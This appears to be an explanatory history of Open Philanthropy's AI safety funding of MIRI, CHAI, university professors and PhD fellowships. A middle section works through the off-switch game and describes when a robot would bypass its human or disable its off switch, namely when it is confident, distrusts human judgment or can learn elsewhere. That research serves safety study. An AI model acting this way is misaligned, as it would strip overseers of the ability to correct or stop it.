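Suppose research would get a lukewarm review 80% of the time if it had made real progress and 95% of the time if it had not. A funder who began 50% confident of real progress should be about 46% confident after a lukewarm review, which is hardly a reason to change a grant.

The argument is sound, but MIRI's forecasts were not good enough to show that it applied here. Soares gave the paper on self-reasoning programs only a 10% chance of a good outside review, and it did best. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the pattern-learning result incorrect. One outside reviewer found several problems in its proofs and could not confirm the result, but suspected they could be fixed. Taylor then published clarifications. The reviewers could evidently distinguish among MIRI's papers and admire unusual work when they thought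 it was well done.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had a more basic complaint about judging the work by its difficulty. He argued, in comments that Soares included in his reply, that progress at this stage meant getting clearer about the problem. For example, many people assume that an off switch would make an AI system safe, without asking whether the system would have a reason to interfere with it. Stuart Armstrong of FHI had proposed making a system indifferent to whether anyone used the switch. The proposal failed, but Yudkowsky still counted it as progress because people who knew about it would no longer take the off switch for granted. He expected the ideas that eventually worked to be so simple that reviewers would think they could have come up with them.

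This is a fair point about many good ideas, but it leaves a funder with very little evidence to judge by, since important and unimportant simple ideas can look much the same for years. Open Philanthropy had already spoken to MIRI at length and consulted other safety researchers, and saw no compelling alternative way to measure progress.

Christiano's opinion is probably the best evidence in MIRI's favour. He had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem more deeply. But he had worked with MIRI, which may have made him more sympathetic, and he was optimistic only compared with the others. A few months later he published his argument for putting prosaic alignment first.

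In his reply, Soares traced most of the disagreement to two questions. The first was how hard it would be to align the first smarter-than-human systems without a principled understanding of how they reasoned. He accepted that people would probably lack this understanding, but he thought alignment without it would be much harder than the advisers expected. The second was whether basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first, and he was more hopeful than they were that it could. Someone who agreed with him on both could accept every criticism of the papers and still want to fund the programme.

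MIRI described the reviews as "generally negative" and the criticisms as reasonable. But it valued the two papers on logical uncertainty more highly than the reviewers did, because those papers had led directly to logical induction.

### The larger grants of 2017 and 2019

Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 that it would probably renew the grant after a year and reassess MIRI in more depth after two. By then it would probably want a stronger case for agent foundations, impressive results from the machine learning programme, or some other new benefit. In October 2017, well before the two-year reassessment was due, it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the previous rate.

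"Logical Induction," which MIRI had published in September 2016, was the main reason for the change. It was more substantial than the two papers it grew out of. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that their one requirement about traders and prices had many useful consequences. For example, a reasoner that meets this requirement can learn to predict patterns among mathematical statements long before it has the resources to check them. It also learns accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs without the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

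A machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded as outstanding in the field gave the paper a very positive review. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* that it had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It was still sceptical on balance because of its advisers' opinions, but it now had a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", particularly because the research was so different from other work on AI safety.

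Open Philanthropy put a lot of weight on a single anonymous review, which it did not publish. It also did not say how many similar people it had asked, which affects how much one enthusiastic response means. It did say that it would not normally make a comparable grant on such evidence alone, and that it was adding the review to the other reasons it had given in 2016. The new evidence was still relevant because it concerned the one result that the outside academics had not been able to read.

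The other reason was that Open Philanthropy had become less worried that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI's approach. This had been a risk in 2016, when it had made few grants in the field, but a year later it had made several more.

The size of the grant depended on MIRI's budget as well as its research. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organisation's funding, to keep it from becoming too dependent, and made the larger grant conditional on MIRI raising the rest elsewhere.

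In February 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another two-year grant, which overlapped with the first. The grant was originally $2,112,500, according to MIRI (2019), which calculated that Open Philanthropy's support would rise from $1.4 million in 2018 to about $2.31 million in 2019. In November Open Philanthropy increased the grant to $2,652,500. It saw the basic arguments for and against funding MIRI much as before, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, but this time a committee had set the amount.

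The committee was a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers. Each member proposed how to divide a fixed budget among several organisations in effective altruism, and Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* that it was struggling to understand these organisations well enough to oversee them properly. It also warned that other donors sometimes seemed to think it had investigated them more deeply than it had. The 2016 review of MIRI had been unusually thorough, but the 2019 grant did not follow a similar review.

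Open Philanthropy's funding for MIRI therefore grew much faster than its confidence in MIRI's research. A funder can reasonably support work that will probably fail if success would be valuable enough and few others will pay for it. MIRI's *April 2020 newsletter* (2020) announced a further $7,703,750 over two years, the largest grant MIRI had received up to then. That was about $3.9 million a year, more than twice the annual sum Open Philanthropy had declined to give in 2016.

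## Grants to university researchers, from CHAI onward

Open Philanthropy's plan for the field depended much more on universities than on MIRI. Daniel Dewey, who ran its AI grants, described the plan in a 2017 talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. He said a research field has a chicken-and-egg problem. Students need professors to supervise them, and professors need students interested in the subject. Both need workshops to work out which questions matter most, but they are also the people who organise those workshops. Dewey thought money could get all three started.

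He was confident of this only for technical research, because machine learning departments already had people with most of the necessary skills. Open Philanthropy also wanted experts on what governments and companies should do about advanced AI, but he admitted it did not know where to find them.

Dewey argued that field-building was among the best options even if transformative AI arrived by 2036. PhD students already knew a lot of machine learning and could start thinking about alignment immediately. A student who began in 2017 would probably finish by about 2023, more than a decade before 2036. The argument is much weaker if powerful AI is only three or four years away, but few people in 2017 expected that.

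Dewey also liked field-building because he could measure it. A funder can count the people working in a field and see which grants made it grow, but can't run several experiments on the long-term future and compare the results. He acknowledged that growth might turn out to be the wrong target, since a field can easily grow by attracting people whose work does little to reduce the risk.

To guard against this, Dewey spent a lot of time with professors and students before making large grants. The problems Open Philanthropy cared about were slightly unusual and hard to explain in a call for proposals, so it gave some professors small planning grants to pay for their time during these conversations. It also held a workshop for current and potential grantees, and Dewey was pleased with how quickly they took to the subject. Most of its support for students went through their professors, but it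 was about to offer PhD fellowships too.

### The launch of CHAI

The largest of the early academic grants came in August 2016, when Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley, $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) under Stuart Russell. Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths of Berkeley joined him, along with four professors from Cornell and the University of Michigan.

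Open Philanthropy gave three reasons for wanting a centre. It would make it easier for curious researchers to learn about AI safety, and some might change careers. It would let researchers already committed to the subject spend more time on it. If well funded and based at a major university, it would also help establish the work as a normal part of machine learning. Open Philanthropy added that successful philanthropic efforts to build fields had very often included new academic centres. This is limited evidence that centres help, because unsuccessful efforts may have founded just as many.

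It also thought highly of Russell, whom it considered more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any mainstream academic of similar seniority. Russell told Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, that he hoped to find excellent PhD students and postdocs and start training them.

Russell estimated that CHAI could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grant came to only $1.1 million a year. Russell also had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but had already committed most of it. He had applied to the National Science Foundation for another $7 million to $10 million. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result, because such grants were very competitive and it knew of no other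 likely source of substantial money. It understood that Russell would not have announced a centre without a large new grant, so CHAI probably depended on Open Philanthropy's money.

Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of its technical advisers would think CHAI had a reasonably good reputation. Its account of the grant doesn't give the outcome. CHAI's budget for 2019 was around $3 million, so its spending had probably reached $2 million by the deadline in August 2018 or soon afterwards. Its reputation was good by then. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI* cites a 2017 recommendation in which Dewey, who was not one of the advisers, saw some evidence that CHAI was helping the technical field grow. The forecast therefore probably came true, but since 50% forecasts should be wrong half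 the time, one result is almost no evidence of how good Open Philanthropy's judgment was.

CHAI grew quickly. Andrew Critch moved there from MIRI in 2018 as its first research scientist, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. By the 2020–21 academic year, CHAI was funding and training 25 to 30 PhD students, according to Founders Pledge, and it usually took about seven interns a year. Its annual workshop drew 85 people in 2019 and 150 in 2020, when it was held online.

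Open Philanthropy continued to fund CHAI. In November 2019 it added $200,000 over two years for research by students and postdocs, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. It also gave $705,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate organisation that hired machine learning researchers to work with CHAI. It then renewed its support for CHAI for five more years. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists the renewal at $11,955,246 after a revision in April 2024, or about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the annual rate of the original grant.

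CHAI relied heavily on Open Philanthropy. According to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, by June 2022 CHAI had received over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a little over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. CHAI had other donors, but Open Philanthropy had provided about 95% of the money from these three.

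### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

CHAI's main technical idea was that a machine should try to give people what they want while remaining uncertain about what that is. Russell's group had begun to develop the idea a few months before the centre opened.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from someone's behaviour, instead of learning behaviour from a reward. A robot that watches a person make coffee every morning might conclude that she values coffee. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues pointed out two problems with using this method for alignment. The first is that the robot could end up wanting coffee for itself. The second is that a person making coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because she won't stop to explain the steps or show the robot where she keeps the spare coffee.

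"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models the interaction between a human and a robot as a game in which both receive the same reward. The reward depends on a quantity θ (theta), which stands for the human's preferences. The human knows θ, but the robot has only probabilities for its possible values, which it revises as it sees what the human does. Because they share a reward, the human does better by teaching and the robot does better by learning, so the designer doesn't have to program either as a separate goal.

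In one of their examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose that θ is 0.51, so the human likes paperclips very slightly more, and that the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the human simply does what is best for her own two items, she makes two paperclips. A robot that takes this at face value concludes only that θ is above 0.5, so its average estimate is 0.75, and it makes 90 paperclips. These are worth

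90 × 0.51 = 45.9.

But 50 of each would have been worth

50 × 0.51 + 50 × 0.49 = 50.

The human would do better to make one of each, to show that she has no strong preference. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's if the robot understands the signal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that acting as an expert would when working alone is not always the best way to teach a robot, even one that expects to watch an expert.

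They also showed that the players can do as well as possible by considering only the current situation and the robot's current beliefs about θ, rather than the whole history of the game. This makes the best strategies much easier to compute, though still hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a faster method and applied it to a cooking task with three ingredients and various possible recipes. The paper acknowledged that the work was "still far from" solving the problem in the real world, where the possibilities are continuous and much more numerous.

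Another problem is that these solutions assume the human and robot can coordinate perfectly in advance. Jaime Fernández Fisac, then a PhD student at CHAI, and his colleagues later replaced this assumption with models from cognitive science, in which the human tries to be instructive and the robot accounts for her imperfect rationality. According to CHAI's *Our People*, their results suggested that this made robots better collaborators.

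### The off-switch game

An AI system might resist being switched off even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. Earlier work by MIRI and Stuart Armstrong could at best make a system indifferent to its off switch. CHAI's researchers wanted the robot to have a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a robot is considering an action but does not know how good it would be for the human. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off.

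Say that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts immediately, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

If it waits, and the human knows which case it is, she allows the good action and stops the bad one. The expected value is then

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot's only aim is to benefit the human, so it should wait for her decision, which gives it useful information that it would lose by disabling the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

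The gain from deferring disappears when the robot is certain of the action's value. If it is sure that the action is worth +10, acting and deferring to a perfect human both give 10, so it has no reason to disable or protect the switch. If it expects the human to press the switch by mistake 10% of the time, deferring is worth only 9, so it will bypass the human.

Human error also matters when the robot is uncertain. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whichever case it is. In the original example, deferring is now worth

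0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−10) × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

If the human errs 10% of the time, deferring to her is worth 5, still much better than the 2 from acting. If she errs 40% of the time, deferring is also worth 2, so it has no advantage over acting. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, where *e* is her error rate, so the robot will defer only if she errs less than 5% of the time. With these payoffs, the robot defers if it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than it is.

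People would sometimes want a robot to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. But the same reasoning is dangerous if the robot is confident and mistaken about what people want, because that is when they most need an off switch and the robot has no incentive to let them use it.

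Designers need to give the robot the right amount of uncertainty about what people want, not as much as possible. A robot with no idea what people want cannot choose a useful action to propose, and the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. The game also left out other ways for the robot to learn about the human's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself whether to act.

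Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning was valuable because it turned a vague argument about whether machines would resist shutdown into a problem with clear assumptions, which other researchers could change one at a time. Founders Pledge credits it with a proof that it leads to AI systems that are "necessarily deferential to humans", but the toddler example shows that the actual result was narrower.

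### Grants to other professors

Open Philanthropy made three large grants to other machine learning groups in 2017. Percy Liang of Stanford received $25,000 in March to plan his research, and then $1,337,600 over four years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, he would spend about 20% of his research time on the project and employ about three graduate students. His possible topics included defending systems against deliberate attacks, checking that software does what its designers intended, getting a system to detect when its answers may be unreliable, and giving it instructions in ordinary language.

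In July Yoshua Bengio and two other professors in Montreal received $2.4 million over four years. Bengio and his co-investigators at the Université de Montréal received $1.6 million of this, and Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup of McGill University shared the other $800,000. Bengio's group was one of the leading academic centres for deep learning, and Open Philanthropy wrote in *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) that many of the most talented people in machine learning spent time there before moving to other universities or to companies. One commenter on a LessWrong post about the grant, *mila gets a grant for ai safety research*, recalled that Bengio had been "pretty dismissive of the whole issue" three years before, and credited a Future of Life Institute conference with changing his mind.

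In October, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan at Berkeley received the third grant, $1,450,016 over four years. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* states that each would spend about 20% of their time on the project, with help from four graduate students. They planned to study how robots misbehave when designers give them the wrong objective.

Berkeley received more money over the next two years. Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar got $1,145,000 over three years to make learning systems more robust and easier to interpret (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)*). Jacob Steinhardt, by then a professor there, got $1,111,000 over three years to support students working on robustness and on how machines might learn people's values (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*). Steinhardt was well qualified, but he had also been a technical adviser to Open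 Philanthropy.

Several grants around 2021 funded research on adversarial robustness, the study of how to make systems resist inputs designed to fool them. For example, an attacker can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people see no difference but an image recognition network misidentifies it. Open Philanthropy described the case for this research when it explained an earlier gift of $100,000 to the Stanford security researchers Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr. It called the research a promising way to ensure that models do the right thing in general, because it tests their worst-case performance. One of the later grants, Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*, also covered situations unlike those in a system's training.

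| Researcher | University | Amount over three years | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Good Ventures |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | Good Ventures |
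| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Open Philanthropy |

These seven grants total about $3.7 million, less than a third of CHAI's renewal. Four went to researchers early in their careers, Schmidt, Tsipras, Jia and Xie, who had more time to build their work around the subject. Open Philanthropy also began supporting Aditi Raghunathan in August 2021 and later gave Carnegie Mellon $343,235 for her work on inputs that cause models to make mistakes.

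### Did professors just relabel their existing work?

A professor offered money for AI safety has an incentive to describe existing work as safety research. The grants did little to prevent this. Liang's topics were all recognisable problems in machine learning. Open Philanthropy thought Bengio's group was already fairly well funded, and Bengio was free to change his projects. Dewey noticed that academics at his workshop were exploring ideas close to their previous fields, though he thought they were approaching them in a more useful way.

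Open Philanthropy set conditions on the grants but did not answer this objection directly. It would probably not renew Bengio's grant in 2020 if he spent half or more of the money on research directions it did not find promising. It planned to speak to him after six months and then every year. Liang would give a detailed update about every six months, and whether his grant was renewed would depend partly on how many students entered the field through his group.

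It also accepted that it might be wrong about which research was useful. Its advisers had reservations about parts of both professors' plans, but it chose to keep talking to the professors instead of insisting on a fixed agenda. Liang had already persuaded Dewey that one line of research was more useful than Dewey had thought. This was a reasonable approach in a new field, but it made relabelling harder to identify, because a funder that expects to change its mind about what counts as good safety research will find it hard to say that a professor has failed to do any.

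Levine and Dragan's proposal, *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, combined old and new work. They planned to build on robots and algorithms they already had. One of Levine's earlier robots had learned to grasp objects and developed an overwhelming preference for rubber erasers, because early on it had found a good way to pick them up. Levine and Dragan also proposed experiments that an ordinary robotics project would have little reason to run, so if they carried these out, the grant funded more than existing work under a new name. In one, they would ask a robot to deliver a container of liquid when it could make the job easier by emptying the container first. In another, they would physically stop a robot during a task and see whether it learned to avoid them.

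The objection is strongest for the robustness grants, since many researchers already studied adversarial examples for other reasons. But the subject remained important as systems became more capable. Russell (2023) describes in *Progress Report* how CHAI researchers, including Levine and the PhD student Adam Gleave, found a simple way to beat Go programs stronger than any human player. The strategy was too silly to fool any person. Safety researchers have good reason to care that a superhuman system can fail this badly.

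The CHAI grant most clearly paid for new work, because the center set out to study a problem that few academics had considered. The effect of grants to other professors depended largely on their students. A familiar project could still be worthwhile if it introduced several students to alignment, but only if they went on to work on it.

Open Philanthropy seems to have been satisfied with Liang's work. It renewed his support with $1.5 million over three years, and in July 2024 it gave Stanford $2,937,000 for a project he led to measure how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. It also gave Bengio's institute, by then called Mila, another $2 million over two years for AI safety research.

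### CHAI and its alumni by 2026

CHAI was still running in 2026, when the five-year renewal was due to end. Its faculty included Russell, Abbeel and Dragan, and Dragan's own laboratory had received another $775,000 in February 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*. CHAI's staff now also worked on AI policy and on recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media. Russell reports that in the year to April 2023 CHAI's students published 32 papers, while he advised governments and helped get recommender systems classed as "high-risk" in the European Union's AI Act.

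CHAI lists 22 alumni, and their jobs give some idea of what the money achieved. Five are professors, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT, Fisac at Princeton and Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford. Five work at independent AI safety organisations. Gleave founded one of these, FAR AI, and Dan Hendrycks directs another, the Center for AI Safety. Three work at Google DeepMind and two at OpenAI.

The list leaves out some former students and includes people who were at Berkeley before the centre existed, such as Sadigh, who started her PhD in 2012, and Hadfield-Menell, who started his in 2013. Some of the people listed would probably have had similar careers without CHAI.

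Rohin Shah is a better example of what Dewey had in mind. He began his PhD in 2014 on program synthesis, the automatic writing of software, and joined CHAI in his fourth year after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important. He already had the technical training and could change subjects quickly because his own university had a group he could join. He then left for DeepMind, as did several others. CHAI helped make AI safety an academic subject, but about as many of its listed alumni now work at DeepMind and OpenAI as hold professorships.

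## Fellowships and other routes for new researchers, 2018–2022

In 2018 Open Philanthropy began paying PhD students directly through the Open Phil AI Fellowship and let them choose their own research, whereas professors with its grants strongly influenced what their students worked on. Daniel Dewey, who thought a new field needed students as much as professors, led the selection. MIRI and OpenAI started much shorter programmes the same year. MIRI paid programmers to retrain, and OpenAI took on beginners as apprentices.

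### How the Open Phil AI Fellowship worked

Each fellow received $40,000 a year to live on, $10,000 a year for research costs, and full tuition and fees, according to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020). Funding lasted from the year of selection to the end of the fifth year of the PhD, so someone chosen after two years of study got three years. Students in any country could apply, working on any topic in AI.

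Bergal (2021), in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, told a mailing list for women in machine learning that students who already had funding were also welcome. Several fellows had funding and little need for more. Lydia Liu of Berkeley had a fellowship from Microsoft, and Clare Lyle was at Oxford on a Rhodes scholarship. For them, the award mainly offered freedom from other funders' conditions and a group of like-minded students to talk to. Open Philanthropy planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year.

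According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, the fellowship looked for students with strong academic records, technical skill, sound reasoning and a desire to make AI's long-term effects on the world central to their work. Only the last criterion concerned AI risk, and a student could meet it without planning to work on alignment. Fellows had a "broad mandate" to work out which research was most valuable and act on their conclusions.

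Open Philanthropy published a list of promising topics for applicants, collected from its technical advisers and other researchers. Most of the topics fell into three groups. Reward learning covered ways for a system to learn goals that are too complicated to write down. For example, a system told only to maximise the money in a bank account might commit crimes to do it. Reliability meant good behaviour in situations unlike those in training, including ones that an attacker had set up. Interpretability meant being able to inspect a trained network and understand its decisions. The list was based on the assumption that people would build powerful AI with the methods most used at the time, which was also the starting point of Christiano's prosaic alignment. But Open Philanthropy encouraged applications on other topics and expected fellows to find better ones.

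### Numbers and costs

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Acceptance rate | Total amount | Cost per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | over 180 | about 3.9% | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | over 175 | about 4.6% | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | over 380 | about 2.6% | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 4 or 5 | 397 | 1.0% or 1.3% | $1.0 or $1.3 million | $250,000 or $260,000 |
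| 2022 | 11 | not given | unknown | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

Open Philanthropy's fellowship was hard to get from the start and soon became much harder. Over the first four rounds, Open Philanthropy received more than 1,100 applications for about 30 places. Applications more than doubled between 2019 and 2020, and the 2021 class was the smallest of the fellowship's five classes.

Five full years of stipend and research money come to $250,000 before tuition. The 2018 class cost less than that per person, at least partly because some of its members had already started their degrees. The 2022 figure is low for another reason. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid half the cost of five of the eleven fellows, according to Open Philanthropy. If every fellowship cost the same, Open Philanthropy paid for the equivalent of

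6 + 5/2 = 8.5

fellowships, at about $216,000 each.

Some of the totals changed later. Open Philanthropy called them estimates because it could not know future tuition fees or exchange rates. This probably explains why Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* gives $1,135,000 for the same seven 2018 fellows, which is $110,000 less. The 2021 figures are harder to explain. Good Ventures records five fellows and $1.3 million, while Open Philanthropy gives four fellows and $1 million but still lists five names. The $300,000 difference is roughly the amount of one fellowship, so one of the five may have turned the award down or given it up early. Open Philanthropy did not explain the change.

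On the lower figures the whole programme cost about $8.7 million, less than the second CHAI grant alone.

### What the fellows worked on

Open Philanthropy published a short description of each fellow's research when it made the award. Of the 41 people it named, 13 described work on getting AI systems to learn or follow what people want, or on keeping them safe as they became more capable. Smitha Milli of Berkeley, for example, studied how a system could learn a user's preferences from behaviour that was not fully rational. About 13 others worked on reliability, robustness or interpretability. These topics were on Open Philanthropy's list, but many researchers study them for reasons unrelated to advanced AI.

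The other 15 had no obvious connection to safety, and some were doing capabilities research. Noam Brown, in the 2018 class, had built Libratus, the first program to beat top human players at no-limit poker. Aidan Gomez, in the 2019 class, was looking for ways to scale neural networks "towards trillions of parameters", according to Open Philanthropy. Cody Coleman, in the 2020 class, worked on making state-of-the-art models cheaper to produce.

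Classifying fellows from a one-paragraph description of each takes some guesswork. Ethan Perez, also in the 2020 class, wanted to develop learning algorithms that could eventually answer questions people cannot. That could be capabilities research, but it is also close to scalable oversight, since nobody can train such a system by simply marking its answers right or wrong.

Only three of the 25 fellows in the first three classes described work on human values or the safety of more capable systems, compared with ten of the 16 in the last two. Open Philanthropy may have become stricter about what it wanted, or more students may have been interested in alignment by then. The second explanation has some support, because at least five of the eleven fellows chosen in 2022 had studied, interned or done research at CHAI. At least seven fellows across the five classes had supervisors whom Open Philanthropy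 was already funding, such as Percy Liang and Jacob Steinhardt, so the fellowship and the grants to professors partly funded the same groups.

### Where the fellows went

A few fellows clearly stayed in safety research or moved into it, including Dan Hendrycks and Adam Gleave, the two CHAI alumni who went on to head or found safety organisations. Perez joined Anthropic and did safety research there. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023), Lauro Langosco helped assess grants as a guest manager at a fund for work on long-term risks, though this is little evidence of what his main job was.

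Two of the first class became academics. Aditi Raghunathan continued her work on robustness at Carnegie Mellon, again with Open Philanthropy funding. By 2020, Chris Maddison was one of two supervisors of Dami Choi, a PhD student at the University of Toronto who won a fellowship herself that year. Dewey had hoped that fellows would become professors and train students in this way, although Choi's project, which aimed to make the training of neural networks faster, more reliable and easier to interpret, was only partly about safety.

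By contrast, Gomez co-founded Cohere, which builds language models, and Brown joined OpenAI, where he worked on making models better at reasoning.

Open Philanthropy described the fellows only up to the date of their awards, so its descriptions do not show whether the other 33 went into safety research, other machine learning work, a frontier lab or a university post. The eight are also not a representative sample, because people who lead safety organisations or large companies are the easiest to trace.

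It is also hard to credit the fellowship with the successes. Hendrycks was already working on "the components necessary for safe AI" when he applied. Gleave was in the fifth year of his PhD and had spent much of it on problems of this kind. The best evidence of the fellowship's influence would be students who arrived with other interests and came to work on alignment through the other fellows, but none of the eight is a clear case.

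### The end of the fellowship

Open Philanthropy made the last awards in April 2022. Its list of fellowship grants has no later class and gives no reason for stopping.

The nearest equivalent now is Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, which pays for graduate study, career changes and periods of independent study. Coefficient Giving does not call it a successor to the fellowship, and the two overlapped, since Coefficient Giving was making grants of this kind by early 2020. The terms are very different. Applicants have to explain how their plans would help reduce a global catastrophic risk, and one of the examples given is a student who wants a machine learning PhD to work on AI risk. Coefficient Giving may also turn down good candidates who can get equivalent money elsewhere, whereas such candidates were welcome to apply for the fellowship.

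One past recipient, Alexandra Souly, was a software engineer at Microsoft who used her grant to take a master's degree in machine learning. She then interned at CHAI and joined the UK AI Security Institute, where she tests frontier models for signs of misalignment. Coefficient Giving chose the four stories it published, so they don't show how often the programme works.

In 2021, the Future of Life Institute began a fellowship with a narrower focus, the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship. It is for students who plan to work on the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival, or who could not otherwise afford to. The institute is not taking applications in the fall of 2026 while it reconsiders the programme.

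### Retraining programmers and hiring beginners

In June 2018 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 for a retraining program, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*. The program would be a faster route into AI safety than a PhD. MIRI planned to give stipends and guidance to programmers and other technical people who were thinking of switching to the field. It expected each person to need three to six months, and thought that a stipend would make it easier to leave a job (Open Philanthropy).

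Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI was small. In *Funding for alignment research*, Christiano (2017) had offered independent researchers $10,000 a month from a total of about $120,000. At that rate, MIRI's grant would have covered 15 months of work, or between two and five people. MIRI may have paid less per person and supported more people, but Open Philanthropy's account of the grant includes no results. Open Philanthropy also gave about $159,000 in scholarships to two AI researchers in 2018, with the stated aim of growing technical AI safety (Open Philanthropy). So while the fellowship left students free to choose, Open Philanthropy was also paying a few people specifically to enter the field.

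The OpenAI Fellows programme was a paid six-month apprenticeship for people with no formal background in AI. Fellows spent the first two months on a course of reading and study. Each had a mentor and joined one of OpenAI's research teams. OpenAI (2018) suggested reinforcement learning with several agents, generative models (which produce text or images) and robotics as topics.

OpenAI's first six fellows, who included people from theoretical physics and bioengineering, had all contributed to papers by December 2018, and OpenAI hired several of them. One was Sam McCandlish, later a co-founder of Anthropic, who found a predictable trade-off between the amount of experience a system needs and the time it takes to train. The second class also had six members, and OpenAI hired all of them (OpenAI 2019).

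OpenAI's programme shows that a company with mentors, computers and jobs to offer could quickly turn a capable outsider into a researcher. By comparison, MIRI could offer a stipend and advice, and a PhD takes about five years. However, OpenAI was training people for AI research in general, and its suggested topics were capabilities research. Whether a fellow later worked on safety depended on OpenAI's needs and the fellow's interests.

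By 2026 OpenAI had a separate fellowship for outside safety researchers, and Anthropic ran a similar one, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026). OpenAI gives its new fellows a stipend, computing power and a mentor, but no access to its internal systems. The apprentices of 2018 had better access because they worked inside its research teams.

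### Whether to tell promising people what to work on

In 2018 nobody could say with much confidence which research would make advanced AI safe. Open Philanthropy's advisers disagreed with MIRI about this and doubted parts of Liang's and Bengio's plans. This uncertainty gave funders some reason to pick excellent people and let them choose their own research. An open fellowship also attracts students who would never apply for one labelled AI safety, and it gives applicants no reason to present an old project as safety research. If a few of these students became professors who took the risks seriously, they might influence many others.

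The objection is that most people who are free to work on anything will keep doing what they were doing. PhD students still need a supervisor who is interested in their topic and papers that other researchers will respect. The early classes partly support this objection, since so few of their members were working on alignment when they won. Some of the money may also have sped up capabilities research, although people like Brown and Gomez would almost certainly have found support elsewhere.

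Counting the fellows who end up in safety research does not settle the matter, because some would have gone there anyway. Suppose that a fellowship costs *C*, that a share *p* of fellows go into safety research, and that a share *q* of the same people would have done so without it. Each additional safety researcher then costs

*C* / (*p* − *q*).

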